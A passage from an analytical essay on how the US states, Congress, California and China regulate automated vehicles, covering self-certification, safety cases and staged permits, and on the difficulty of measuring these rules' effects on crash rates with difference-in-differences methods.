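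The new Texas procedure is still close to self-certification. The company declares that its vehicles meet conditions much like Arizona's and gives the state a plan for police and firefighters. The important change is that the department can now restrict, suspend or withdraw an authorisation if the vehicles endanger the public. Previously, Texas required no authorisation, so it had none to withdraw.

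The law has applied to companies only since late May 2026, so its record is short. ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026) introduced it alongside two Waymo incidents in the state that spring, in which one car tried to drive the wrong way in a carpool lane and another drove into floodwater. Both happened before the requirement took effect, so they help explain why Texans might want such a law but are not evidence of how well it works. The Cybercab dispute is more informative, because Texas asks companies to declare that they comply with federal standards, and NHTSA challenged Tesla on that point. A state that accepts such a declaration depends on the federal agency to find out whether it is true.

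Other places are still deciding. The council in Washington, D.C., delayed a vote on allowing driverless services in November 2026, after a debate about jobs as well as safety (Collins, 2026, *Amid Questions About Workforce Development, Autonomous Vehicle Legislation Fails in Committee*). Driverless trucks have met public resistance and lawsuits while states write rules for them (Chenoweth, 2026, *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*). Cities often have the least say. San Francisco took its complaints about Waymo to Washington in July, after traffic jams on Independence Day and malfunctions during a power cut (DiFeliciantonio, 2026, *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington*).

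### The SELF DRIVE Act

Carmakers call this variety a patchwork and want Congress to replace it. Debbie Dingell, a Democrat from Michigan, has some sympathy. In Dingell (2026), *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery*, she complained that successive administrations had treated the car industry like a ping-pong ball, which discourages investment. In January 2026 she and Bob Latta, a Republican from Ohio, released a draft of the SELF DRIVE Act, which would be the first federal law devoted to the safety of automated vehicles. Two earlier bills of the same name, from 2017 and 2021, failed.

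The bill would make every maker of an automated driving system write a safety case before selling it. The text introduced in February, reproduced in Bill Sponsor's *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026), calls for evidence that the system "will not present an unreasonable risk of accidents, death, or injury". The maker would have to explain how the system detects pedestrians and cyclists, responds to emergency vehicles and school buses, follows local traffic law and recognises the limits of its operating conditions. NHTSA would have until September 2027 to write a standard requiring a safety case for each version of a system. The bill does not define "version", so it is unclear whether a monthly update would need a new one.

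The maker would certify that it had completed the safety case and give it to NHTSA on request, but would not need the agency's approval. The safety case is also central to the UN rules, but those rules require an examiner to review it and make safety management and monitoring compulsory. The January text, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (Latta, 2026), let makers describe their safety management, control of software changes and monitoring of vehicles in use, but did not require them to. The February bill dropped those passages.

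Companies would report serious crashes to a new national data repository, which would replace the federal reporting order for automated driving systems. Every quarter for five years, they would also report the miles their systems had driven, which researchers badly need to calculate crash rates. But the sponsors weakened the reporting duty between January and February. They extended the deadline for reporting a crash from 20 days in the draft to 30 in the bill. The draft counted any crash with a police report, while the bill requires something more serious, such as an injury that sends someone to hospital, an airbag deployment or a collision with a pedestrian. The bill also drops the requirement to report whether the car was outside its operating conditions at the time, one of the first things an investigator would want to know.

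The bill would also stop federal standards from requiring manual controls in vehicles designed to drive themselves at all times, if passengers can tell the vehicle to stop and then get out. Companies like Zoox would have much less need for exemptions. NHTSA could let companies carry paying passengers in test vehicles that do not meet the standards, within limits meant to prevent them from presenting a full launch as a test.

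If the maker produced a safety case, states could not ban the sale of its system or require it to report serious crashes to state officials, who would use the federal repository instead.

### Objections and changes to the bill

Brooks told the subcommittee in January that the safety case was "effectively a quiz that the manufacturers write themselves, grade themselves". He pointed out that companies could launch without telling the public and without any federal evaluation. If something went wrong, people would have to rely on NHTSA's power over defects, which he called slow and often ineffective. He also wanted companies to report incidents short of a crash.

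His broadest objection was that the bill would take away state protection without replacing it. Congress normally overrides state law so that a federal rule can work without conflict, but under this bill a document in the company's own files would override it. Brooks feared that states could lose control over traffic law, insurance, inspections and much else, and that victims might find it harder to sue. Companies could also use their contracts to send passengers' claims to private arbitration, where a fault might stay secret.

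The sponsors addressed part of this. The February bill lists powers that states would keep, including those over traffic law, registration, inspections, congestion, insurance and general consumer protection. Like the draft, it says that meeting the federal requirements does not exempt anyone from common-law liability. It would also let NHTSA penalize a company that failed to write an adequate safety case. But the bill does not address arbitration, and a company could still launch before anyone in government had read its safety case.

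Supporters can reply that requiring a safety case is an improvement on present federal law, which does not require one. That reply is less persuasive in a state whose own rules would disappear. Sidley also noted that the bill's requirements use words such as "appropriately" and "sufficient", whose meaning companies could dispute if NHTSA rejected a safety case.

Brooks also criticised the bill for leaving out Level 2 systems, which would let companies like Tesla avoid its duties by telling drivers to supervise. He said Level 2 vehicles had been implicated in far more deaths and injuries over the past decade than Levels 3, 4 and 5 combined. There are also far more Level 2 vehicles, so these totals can't be used to compare danger per mile, but they do show that the bill would do little about the systems involved in most of the harm so far.

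On 10 February the subcommittee approved the bill by 12 votes to 11. Dingell had withdrawn her sponsorship and voted no, but she still expected Congress to agree on a bipartisan law, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). The full committee approved 16 other bills in May, and its members still had not agreed on this one in June, as Peters and colleagues noted. PolicySoup's *H.R. 7390 (119th) Passage Likelihood*, a bill tracker, lists it as still in committee. One of the bill's deadlines, for the rule creating the data repository, passed on 30 September.

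### Driverless trucks and the end of the session

The proposal for automated trucks has had more success in Congress, perhaps because it requires more of companies. The BUILD America 250 Act, a five-year, $580 billion transport bill, passed the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee on 22 May by 62 votes to 2. It would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national safety standard for automated commercial vehicles. Makers would have to show through a safety case that a truck performs at least as safely as one with a human driver.

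The bill would require a person on board any automated vehicle that carries mainly children or dangerous goods requiring warning signs. People who supervise trucks remotely would need the right licence and would have to work in the United States. Their time watching a truck would count towards legal limits on driving hours. A committee including unions, companies, police and safety groups would advise on further rules, such as how many trucks one remote worker may handle. Existing federal limits on state truck safety rules would extend to automated trucks.

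The full House has not debated or voted on the bill and is unlikely to before the new Congress meets in January, according to Davis (2026) in *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027*, written for the campaign group Transportation for America. Obando (2026) explained in *Infrastructure contractors dodged a funding cliff, but another looms on Dec. 11* that existing transport programmes are running on an extension that expires on 11 December. Congress could still attach provisions to the next extension. Otherwise both bills will lapse, and their supporters will have to reintroduce them. Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the transport committee, wants to start from the BUILD Act's text, while Davis wants him to abandon it.

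### Pre-emption would remove much of the comparison

If Congress overrides state law, researchers will lose much of the variation that makes the United States useful to study. Phoenix had public driverless rides while California was still issuing permits in stages, and Washington, D.C., still has no law allowing a commercial launch. Under the SELF DRIVE Act, a company with a safety case could sell its system in every state at once.

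Some differences between states would remain. Sidley thinks the wording, which concerns making and selling vehicles, may let states regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence. Researchers would then have fewer policies to compare, but they could still compare strict and lenient supervision after launch. Their measurements would also be better, because the repository would give them mileage figures collected in the same way everywhere.

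The law itself would be much harder to judge. Companies improve their software every few weeks. If every state changed its rules on the same day and crash rates fell over the following year, no state would be left under the old rules to show how much of the fall came from the software.

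## The case for permits in stages: California and China

Changing the rules everywhere at once exposes everyone to a new product on the same day. Supporters of staged permits would start with a few vehicles on a few roads, so that faults can show up in real traffic while the small fleet limits the harm.

Suppose a robotaxi has a fault that appears once every 100,000 miles, and the company needs four weeks to notice it and repair every car. If each car drives 50,000 miles a year, a fleet of 100 would run into the fault about four times before the repair, and a fleet of 3,000 about 115 times. The company would learn much the same thing from either fleet. But a fault that appears once every 10 million miles would turn up in the smaller fleet only about once in two years, so the authority might well widen the permit without knowing about it. The authority therefore needs strong powers after the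 last stage, even in a careful staged system.

### Trials for cars, as for medicines

In 2018 London and Danks, two philosophers at Carnegie Mellon University, proposed in *Regulating Autonomous Vehicles* that automated vehicles be regulated much as the United States regulates medicines. They began with a problem in existing vehicle standards. A braking test works because engineers know the conditions in which the brakes must perform, or can count on a driver to judge them. An automated driving system has to judge the conditions itself, and nobody can list in advance every situation it will need to recognise. The human driving test doesn't solve this problem, because it can be short only if examiners assume that someone who copes with a simple course will cope elsewhere, and they cannot assume the same of software.

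London and Danks would therefore have a regulator approve a system for a particular use. They give the example of a truck that carries packages from an airport to a few depots along fixed routes. To send the same truck, with the same software, to any address in a city, the company would need a new review, because the truck would meet situations its earlier record does not cover.

Testing would begin in simulators and on closed tracks, where engineers change the conditions until the system fails, to find its limits. Before the system goes onto public roads, the company would give the regulator details of the hardware and software, and its assumptions about where the system will work.

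In "transitional" testing, the company would make closely monitored trips on public roads, starting in easy conditions and moving to harder ones. It would plan the trips to answer specific questions, such as whether the system recognises a closed lane at night. London and Danks call a claim like two million miles without an accident "relatively uninformative", since the miles may all have been easy. This stage would end when the company believes, and the regulator agrees, that the system can drive by itself within its intended use.

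In "confirmatory" testing, the system does its intended job in ordinary traffic. Trained engineers supervise it at first, log every intervention and look for its cause. The regulator keeps collecting data, as drug regulators do after doctors start prescribing a new medicine. The regulator could demand the company's design and test data, require changes, and limit approval to the conditions in which the system had met its benchmarks.

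Like Yacoub's plan for review before sale, this plan lacks the comparison group that a drug trial has. Confirmatory testing would show whether a system met the regulator's benchmark, but not whether it drove more safely than people do on the same trips.

London and Danks accept that their later stages test the system on people who never agreed to take part. They answer that some faults will appear only in traffic whatever the law requires, so the public is better off with a regulator who can halt the trial. That is a fair reply to supporters of approval before sale, because an examiner can also certify a system with undiscovered faults. London and Danks are less convincing on the drawbacks of their proposal. They expect the benefits to outweigh slower development but estimate neither. They also mention the danger that the industry will capture the regulator, but they don't explain how to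 prevent it.

### California's ladder

California's legislature allowed companies to test automated vehicles with a driver on board in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued rules for such tests in 2014. In April 2018 the DMV added permits for testing with nobody on board and for deployment, which means offering the vehicles to the public. Thirty-six companies hold a permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. Six have received one for driverless testing and three for driverless deployment, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for legislators. These numbers can't show whether the DMV held back unsafe companies or most companies ran out of money or interest.

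A company that wants to carry passengers also needs permission from the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates ride-hailing companies such as Uber. The commission has its own series of permits, for rides with and without a safety driver, and a company can offer free rides before it gets permission to charge. At each step, the company must first have the matching DMV permit.

In January 2023 San Francisco's county transportation authority asked the commission to reject Waymo's plan for commercial service throughout the city, citing emergency calls about automated vehicles that had blocked traffic, in some cases for hours. San Francisco had no vote on the decision, and the commission let Waymo and its rival Cruise expand that August.

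Until April 2026, the DMV's rules required no set number of test miles for moving from one permit to the next, and they required crash reports only from companies still testing. Companies with a deployment permit sent in reports anyway, and federal rules required them to report crashes, but the state itself stopped requiring evidence just when the public began to use the vehicles. London and Danks would have the regulator keep collecting evidence at that point.

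### The rules of April 2026

The California DMV adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. A manufacturer must now test first with a safety driver and then without a driver before it can apply for deployment, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Each phase requires 50,000 miles of testing for a light vehicle and 500,000 for a heavy one, though companies may drive four-fifths of the heavy-vehicle miles in other states. California had previously banned automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds.

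The maker must also submit a safety case that covers at least 14 subjects. DMV staff will assess its substance, with outside experts if needed, according to the law firm Covington. The SELF DRIVE Act would require no such review before launch. California also requires a company to apply again to make any of seven kinds of change, such as operating on different days, and the change can bring a new mileage requirement. London and Danks's delivery truck would get similar treatment.

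The DMV will also receive different data. Companies used to report each "disengagement", when the software switched itself off or a test driver took over for safety. That figure was easy to misread, because a company that told its drivers to take over early could look worse than a reckless one. Companies now report system failures, miles driven, and every case in which a driverless vehicle gets stuck in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it away. For each stuck vehicle, they must state how long it stood there, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle, and whether other vehicles from the same maker stopped at the same time. The DMV previously learned of such cases only from the news and social media.

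During testing, companies must also report hard braking. The DMV counts an event if the vehicle brakes at more than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second and slows by at least 3 metres per second, on a road with a speed limit of at least 35 mph. These events matter because a car that brakes for no good reason may be hit from behind. Rear-end collisions made up 58% of the automated-vehicle crashes that companies reported to the DMV from 2018 to 2022.

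Since 1 July, police officers have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance when an automated vehicle breaks a traffic law. The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver pays fines for tickets and can lose their licence after enough of them. The company has 72 hours to send the notice to the DMV, or 24 hours if the officer thought the vehicle had put someone in danger. The police do not have to notify the DMV themselves, so the department relies on companies to report their own offences.

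The DMV's new power to restrict a permit may be the most useful change. Before April it could only suspend or revoke one, and it had done so to just two companies, Pony.ai and Cruise. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews in August 2023, the DMV persuaded the company to halve its fleet rather than take away its permit. The DMV can now order a smaller fleet, lower speeds, shorter hours, fewer streets, no driving in certain weather, or a person on board. The company can ask the DMV to lift a restriction by submitting data showing how it has fixed the problem. A regulator that can only suspend or revoke permits may hesitate to act, and staged permits work only if the regulator can also reduce what it allows.

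The new rules may not survive intact. The SELF DRIVE Act would override part of the state's crash reporting, and the Teamsters union, which represents many truck drivers, has promised legal action against the rules.

### Pilot zones in China

In China, cities do much of the work that the DMV does in California. Three ministries issued common rules for road tests in 2021, but cities choose which roads or districts to open as pilot zones, review the applications and often add their own requirements. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) decides whether a maker may sell a Level 3 or 4 model. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), a guide on the website NewlyPossible.org, describes dozens of national and local rules.

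A company usually starts with road tests with a safety officer in the car. It then moves to "demonstration application", in which the vehicles carry people or goods, and later to paid trips. To run cars with an empty driver's seat, it has to go through further steps, with a remote safety officer who can intervene. In October 2026 Xpeng received a licence to carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026) described this as the last major test before approval for commercial service.

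Shenzhen, which passed China's first local law on automated vehicles in 2022, lets its districts set detailed requirements. In Pingshan district, a vehicle configuration generally needs 15,000 km of local road tests before it can run with an empty driver's seat, though up to five matching vehicles can share that distance. The company then needs 8,000 km of driverless tests before its first driverless demonstration. Each vehicle must complete 240 hours or 1,000 km of driverless demonstration before it can join a paid pilot.

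Beijing has used closed-course assessments to decide which vehicles may start road tests, and its 2025 rules require operation with a safety officer before driverless operation. Wuhan also assesses the roads. A 2022 local standard explains how to grade a road's risk before opening it to automated vehicles, and a law in force since March 2025 covers roadside equipment that communicates with those vehicles. A good safety record in Wuhan may therefore be partly due to the roads the city chose and equipped.

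Some cities also have firm rules for suspending automated driving. Under Shanghai's latest measures, in force since 30 October, a company must suspend the activity at once after a crash that injures someone or sets off an airbag. It must report the crash within 24 hours and send an analysis within five days. If a driverless test vehicle gets stuck, the company must send someone to the scene within 15 minutes.

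### The first Level 3 approvals

On 15 December 2025 the MIIT approved two Level 3 cars for pilot use on public roads. *China Grants First Open Road Permits to Two L3 Self-Driving EVs* (Wu, 2025) cites an official at the carmaker BAIC as saying that earlier "L3 licences" had allowed only testing. Changan's Deepal SL03 may drive itself at up to 50 km/h in congested traffic in Chongqing, and BAIC's Arcfox Alpha S may drive itself at up to 80 km/h in Beijing. Both must stay in one lane on approved highways and urban expressways. Changan plans to widen its car's operating conditions through software updates as policy changes.

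The Arcfox fleet began its pilot in January on routes that include the Daxing Airport Expressway. Xinhua's *China Focus* (2026) reported that it had covered more than 150,000 km by 16 October, but gave no figures for crashes or driver takeovers. Even a perfect record over that distance would be weak evidence. If human drivers had one police-recorded crash every 800,000 km, they would have about 0.2 crashes in 150,000 km, and probably fewer on an expressway.

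Zhao Fei, the general manager of Changan's parent group, expects Level 3 cars to reach mass production by 2027 and Level 4 services to begin commercial operation in 2028, according to Gasgoo's *Zhao Fei* (2026). On that timetable, the MIIT would have to decide whether to approve large numbers of cars after a short pilot on a few easy roads.

### The Xiaomi crash and driver assistance

Driver assistance spread much faster than Level 3. Gasgoo's *Mandatory NOA Standards Loom* (2026) reported that about 61 million passenger cars in China had a Level 2 system by August 2026. In roughly 15 million of them, the system could also follow a navigation route, changing lanes and taking ramps.

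On 29 March 2025 a Xiaomi SU7 using such a system approached roadworks on an expressway in Anhui province at 116 km/h. Xiaomi said the system detected an obstacle, issued a warning and handed control to the driver. Seconds later the car hit a concrete barrier at about 97 km/h, and three college students died, SpaceDaily reported. The system had been on for less than 20 minutes and had already warned the driver about not holding the wheel, according to Fortune (2025).

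In mid-April the MIIT summoned nearly 60 representatives of carmakers and banned the terms "smart driving" and "autonomous driving" from advertisements for driver assistance, according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2025). It also limited how companies could use remote software updates (Caixin Global, 2025). But the tightening had begun before the crash. On 25 February the MIIT and the market regulator had issued a notice on approval, recalls and remote updates for cars with driver assistance, which the law firm CMS summarised in *MIIT and SAMR Further Strengthening the Administration of Automobile Product Admission*. The crash probably sped up a policy that officials already wanted.

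China's first mandatory standard for Level 2 systems will apply from 1 January 2027 to new models that seek type approval. It recognises three kinds of system: single-lane, multi-lane and route-following. A route-following system may change lanes, but not across a solid line, and must disengage before an intersection. The car must monitor the driver and lock the system for at least 30 minutes after repeated violations. The MIIT considers these requirements stricter than UN Regulation 171 in several respects, including driver monitoring and the conditions in which the system may operate.

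Better monitoring might not have saved the students, because the driver had taken back the wheel before the impact and had only seconds to act. The longer history is also a problem for supporters of staged permits, because stages offer little protection if a maker can avoid them by telling the driver to supervise. China held two Level 3 models to low speeds on a few roads, while Level 2 systems that worked at more than twice the Deepal's speed limit reached tens of millions of cars without a mandatory standard.

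### A national minimum for Levels 3 and 4

On 30 July 2026 China published a mandatory safety standard for Level 3 and 4 systems, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. A recommended version had existed since 2024, but the new standard sets a legal minimum for selling a vehicle, according to SESEC's *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*. The standard covers passenger and goods vehicles but not automated parking.

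A system must perform at least as safely as a qualified and attentive driver. The maker must manage safety throughout the product's life and compile a safety file. Inspectors will review both, then run tests to confirm the results. The MIIT says the standard includes all the core technical requirements of the UN's Global Technical Regulation 26. China will therefore require approval before sale in addition to its local stages.

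A draft revision of China's traffic law, which legislators published for comment in August, would have the authorities treat the maker or importer as the offender if a vehicle broke a traffic law while driving itself. Unlike California's notices, it would also require a maker that blamed something other than the automated driving function to prove it.

### Published distances, private judgement

California and many Chinese cities publish the distances that companies must complete, but completing them is weak evidence of safety. Suppose human drivers have one police-recorded crash every 500,000 miles. A system ten times as dangerous would still have a 37% chance of driving 50,000 miles without a crash, and a safety driver would improve its chances by catching some of its mistakes. California's requirement of 500,000 miles for heavy vehicles is a much stronger test. The same system would almost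 certainly crash over that distance, although one twice as dangerous as a human would still have a 14% chance of avoiding a crash. Pingshan requires 15,000 km (about 9,300 miles), which is enough to reveal only frequent faults.

The decisions therefore rest mainly on judgement. Before the DMV grants a deployment permit, it must be satisfied that the system poses no "unreasonable risk", a term its rules do not define. It also decides whether a testing permit application is "sufficient". The head of China's carmakers' association told Wu that the MIIT follows a principle of "permit when mature", which leaves even more room for discretion.

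Defenders have good reasons to accept this. A regulator cannot demand statistical proof of a low death rate from a fleet it has deliberately kept small. With a fixed mileage requirement, a company could also collect its miles on quiet roads in good weather. London and Danks want the regulator to consult the public, set benchmarks for particular conditions, and revise them as it gains experience.

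But outsiders cannot easily tell a careful decision from a lenient one unless the authority explains itself. California must give public notice before it grants a deployment permit, which helps. If the DMV also published its assessment of each safety case, other experts could check its reasoning, and the mileage requirement would not need to matter so much.

### Cities that want the industry

Chinese cities compete for these companies and the jobs they bring, which gives officials a reason to approve their applications. Wuhan's law on automated driving is called the Regulations on Promoting the Development of Intelligent and Connected Vehicles. In Pingshan, the Development and Reform Bureau, an economic planning office, leads the group that reviews applications. Both Level 3 pilots are in the carmakers' home cities, and the Beijing city government owns BAIC, although it was the MIIT that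 approved the cars.

The law firm Sidley described Chinese regulation as "fragmented, opaque, and often dictated at the municipal level" in *China Moves Toward Nationwide Autonomous Vehicle Regulation* (2026). It also mentioned allegations that the authorities had censored reports of deadly crashes. If those allegations are true, the censorship is a more serious problem for staged permits than any low mileage requirement, because officials can't sensibly widen permission based on a record that leaves out the worst crashes.

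One city's leniency can also affect another. A company applying for a paid pilot in Pingshan can count 30,000 km of earlier demonstration driving from anywhere in China instead of 10,000 km in the district. Yantai, in Shandong province, halves its testing requirement for low-speed driverless vehicles that another city has authorised for commercial use. A strict city therefore depends on other cities' supervision, as countries depend on each other's under mutual recognition. California takes a similar risk with trucks when it accepts test miles driven in states that supervise testing less closely.

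Defenders can reply that city officials deal with the results themselves. If a robotaxi blocks a street in Wuhan, the city has to clear it. Officials also know their own roads. Chongqing, a mountainous city, requires makers to assess their systems on steep gradients, on sharp curves, in tunnels and in fog.

The national government can also overrule cities. It reportedly stopped new permits nationwide after dozens of Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan in spring 2026 (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). Some cities have since resumed issuing them. From July 2027, the mandatory standard will also stop cities from competing by accepting Level 3 and 4 production models that fall below the national minimum. Cities will still be able to compete over which roads to open, how many vehicles to allow and how soon a company can remove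 the safety officer.

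## The case for doubting the comparison

When a city chooses which roads to open and how many robotaxis to allow, those choices affect its crash record, as do its weather, its other drivers and the companies that operate there. Sceptics therefore doubt that anyone can work out the rules' effects by comparing the places that adopted them.

The dates do look like good material for a natural experiment, since they are spread over fifteen years and several kinds of oversight.

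| Place | Form of oversight | First step | Later steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Staged permits | Testing with a driver, 2012 (rules in 2014) | Permits for driverless testing and deployment, April 2018; paid driverless rides across San Francisco, August 2023; mileage requirements, April 2026 |
| Arizona | Company's declaration | Testing, 2015 | Terms for driverless vehicles, 2018; Waymo's public driverless service, October 2020 |
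| Texas | No permit at first, then authorisation based on a declaration | Driverless vehicles, 2017 | Authorisation required, May 2026 |
| Florida | No human operator required; $1 million of liability cover | Driverless vehicles, 2019 | |
| Countries applying UN Regulation 157 | Type approval | Level 3 at up to 60 km/h, adopted June 2020 | Up to 130 km/h, January 2023 |
| European Union | Type approval | Driverless vehicles in small series, August 2022 | Valet parking in unlimited series, 2026 |
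| Netherlands | Type approval | Tesla's driver assistance, April 2026 | Possible EU vote, 15 December 2026 |
| China | City permits and national approval | Common rules for road tests, 2021 | Two Level 3 models in pilots, December 2025; mandatory standard, July 2027 |
| Britain | Authorisation on top of vehicle approval | Act passed, 2024 | Full scheme planned for late 2027 |

Sterling, Roy and Meijer (2026) reported the Dutch approval on 10 April. Florida's terms come from a list of state bills in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025), a survey of research and regulation.

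The table covers driver assistance, Level 3 cars and vehicles with nobody inside, so the governments in it did not adopt one policy at different times. California alone has at least four dates that could count as the day it "allowed" automated vehicles. A researcher has to choose one product, and one date for each place, before calculating anything.

### Comparing changes between places

Arizona and Britain had different crash rates long before anyone built a robotaxi, so comparing their rates today would show very little. A method called difference-in-differences compares changes instead. It takes the change in a place that adopted a policy and subtracts the change over the same period in a place that did not:

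*effect = (A₂ − A₁) − (C₂ − C₁)*

Here *A* is the crash rate in the place that adopted the policy, *C* is the rate in the comparison place, and 1 and 2 mean before and after.

Suppose three jurisdictions, called Early, Late and Never, count injury crashes per 100 million miles of traffic. Early allows robotaxis from the start of year 2, Late allows them from the start of year 3, and Never bans them. Even without robotaxis, the crash rate would fall by 5 a year in all three because ordinary cars are improving. Robotaxis prevent another 10 crashes per 100 million miles in their first year in a jurisdiction and 30 in their second, when there are more of them.

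| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 100 | 85 | 60 |
| Late | 120 | 115 | 100 |
| Never | 90 | 85 | 80 |

Between years 1 and 2, the rate falls by 15 in Early and by 5 in Never. The difference of 10 is the right answer, even though the two places started from different levels.

The method works here because the rate in Early would have fallen by 5 without robotaxis, just as it did in Never. Economists call this the parallel trends assumption. Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, call it "fundamentally untestable", since nobody can observe the rate Early would have had without robotaxis. Researchers can check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years, which would support the assumption but not prove it.

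### How staggered dates mislead the simple estimate

For data covering many places and years, researchers have often fitted a single regression called two-way fixed effects. It gives each place its own level and each year a shift shared by all places, and researchers attribute the remaining pattern to the policy. Goodman-Bacon (2021), in *Difference-in-differences with variation in treatment timing*, showed that the resulting estimate is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods.

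One of those comparisons uses Early as the control for Late. Allowing robotaxis prevented 10 crashes in Late, but in this comparison it appears to have added 10, because between years 2 and 3 the rate falls by 15 in Late and by 25 in Early. The rate fell faster in Early only because robotaxis there were entering their second year and preventing more crashes than before.

A two-way fixed effects regression on all nine figures estimates that robotaxis prevented 10 crashes per 100 million miles. The true average over the three years of permission (two in Early and one in Late) is 16.7. Without Never, the regression estimates an effect of exactly zero. These estimates are wrong because, as Goodman-Bacon showed, the method is reliable only if trends are parallel and the policy's effect stays constant over time. Robotaxis are very unlikely to have a constant effect, since their software changes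 every few weeks and their fleets keep growing.

Callaway and Sant'Anna avoid the problem by estimating a separate effect for each group of adopters in each year and never using a place that has already adopted the policy as a control. For places that adopted in year *g*, the effect in year *t* is:

*ATT(g, t) = (their average change from year g − 1 to year t) − (the average change over the same years in places that never adopted)*

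ATT stands for "average treatment effect on the treated". Between years 1 and 3, the rate fell by 40 in Early and by 10 in Never, so the effect for Early in year 3 is a reduction of 30. The same calculation gives a reduction of 10 for Early in year 2 and for Late in year 3. All three answers are correct. If every place eventually adopts the policy, places that have not yet adopted it can serve as controls until they do.

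A researcher who wants a single figure then has to choose how to average the three. Counting each place equally gives a reduction of 15, while counting each year of permission equally gives 16.7. Callaway and Sant'Anna prefer to count places equally when those with the most to gain may have permitted automated driving first, because counting years gives early adopters extra weight.

Their correction can't fix a study that uses the wrong dates. As *Staggered Adoption DiD Designs with Misclassification and Anticipation* (2025) explains, misdated adoption can bring back comparisons with places that the policy has already partly affected. Suppose a researcher dates Early's approval to year 3, when robotaxis there began charging for rides. Using year 2 as the "before" year then gives an effect of 20 in year 3 instead of the true effect of 30. California's four possible dates could cause this kind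 of error.

The method also assumes that a place keeps a policy once it adopts it, so an authority violates this assumption when it suspends a company's permit. Even if the calculations are correct, the places may not be comparable. When Callaway and Sant'Anna applied their method to minimum wages and teenage employment, they found evidence against parallel trends, even after adjusting for differences between the places.

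### Too few robotaxis to move the total

Economists have used difference-in-differences to study simpler road laws, such as seat belt laws, which US states adopted at different times. A seat belt law applies to nearly every driver at once, and the belts are much the same from state to state.

Robotaxis are still a small part of traffic. If they drive 0.1% of a state's miles and crash 80% less often than people do, the state's overall crash rate falls by 0.08%. The US traffic death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013, according to *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock. That is about 2.4% a year, thirty times the robotaxi effect, so no method could reliably pick out the smaller change.

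Researchers therefore usually study the vehicles themselves. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), for example, compares their crashes in San Francisco with those of human drivers. A good result would suggest that the vehicles are safe there, but it wouldn't show whether California's permits made them safe, because the same company's vehicles might have driven just as well in a state that required no permit.

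No published study appears to have estimated how any government's automated-driving rules affected crash rates. The closest thing is a projection by the industry group Chamber of Progress. *Research on traffic fatalities in NY highlights AVs’ power to save lives* said that full deployment in New York could have prevented 500 deaths and 83,000 injuries between 2018 and 2022. New York had no such deployment, so these figures depend on assumptions about how well the vehicles would have driven and how many people would have used them.

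### Places choose rules, and companies choose places

Governments write rules to suit their roads and industries. In an overview of state laws from about 2018, Brookings, a Washington think tank, interpreted the popularity of platooning laws as a sign that states were interested in commercial uses. In platooning, trucks follow each other closely to save fuel. Many states had also ordered studies of automated driving, but none had yet published its findings.

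Some of these choices bias the comparison less than others. A state with wide roads and dry weather may approve robotaxis because it expects them to do well there. By Callaway and Sant'Anna's reasoning, researchers could still estimate the effect in that state correctly, although the estimate might be wrong for Boston. The problem is worse when a state approves robotaxis after an unusually bad year on its roads. Its crash rate would probably have fallen the next year anyway, and researchers would wrongly attribute that fall to robotaxis.

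Companies also choose where to operate, and they have good reasons to begin on easy roads. Suppose a robotaxi has 2 crashes per million miles in suburbs and 6 in city centres. In a lenient state, where it drives 90% of its miles in suburbs, its overall rate is 2.4. In a strict state where the only profitable market is a crowded city, it drives 90% of its miles in city centres, and its rate is 5.6. The strict state looks more than twice as dangerous even though the vehicle is the same. Researchers could correct for this if companies published their miles by type of road.

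Strict rules can also keep weaker companies out of a state, which benefits its residents and should be counted in a study. But if those companies launch in the next state instead, the rules have moved part of the risk there, and a comparison of the two states would count it twice, once as lower risk in the first state and again as higher risk in the second.

### Different products under one name

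RDW's warning about the two versions of Tesla's system applies to this comparison because the European software "differs substantially" from the American software, as Electrek (2026) reported. If Dutch drivers crash less often with the system than Americans do, the reason could be the Dutch examination, the software, stricter driver monitoring, or Dutch roads.

The versions also differ in age. RDW approved version 2026.3.6, and the day before the announcement Elon Musk was promoting version 15, built on a model with ten times as many parameters, according to The Next Web (2026). American cars can receive new versions without approval, so comparing the two markets in the same month may set an old product against a new one. That delay is partly an effect of the rules.

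### Stricter places may record more

An authority that watches a product closely will hear about more of its failures. European rules require Tesla to report on its system at least once a year, but RDW required monthly reports, according to Tesla North's *How Dutch Regulators Proved Tesla FSD Was Safe Before European Approval* (2026). California has had three sets of reporting requirements for automated vehicles, from NHTSA, the DMV and the Public Utilities Commission. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* notes that someone with only NHTSA's data could count crashes but not calculate a crash rate per mile.

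Suppose a lenient state has 10 crashes per million robotaxi miles and records half of them, while a strict state has 8 and records 90%. The official rates would be 5 and 7.2, so the strict state would look worse even though it is safer. Reporting can also change over time. The review *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States* reports that device makers' safety notices in Britain rose from 62 a year to 757 between 2006 and 2010, while the regulator's own alerts stayed between 73 and 100 a year. Devices are unlikely to have become twelve times as dangerous in four years, so much of the rise probably came from changes in reporting.

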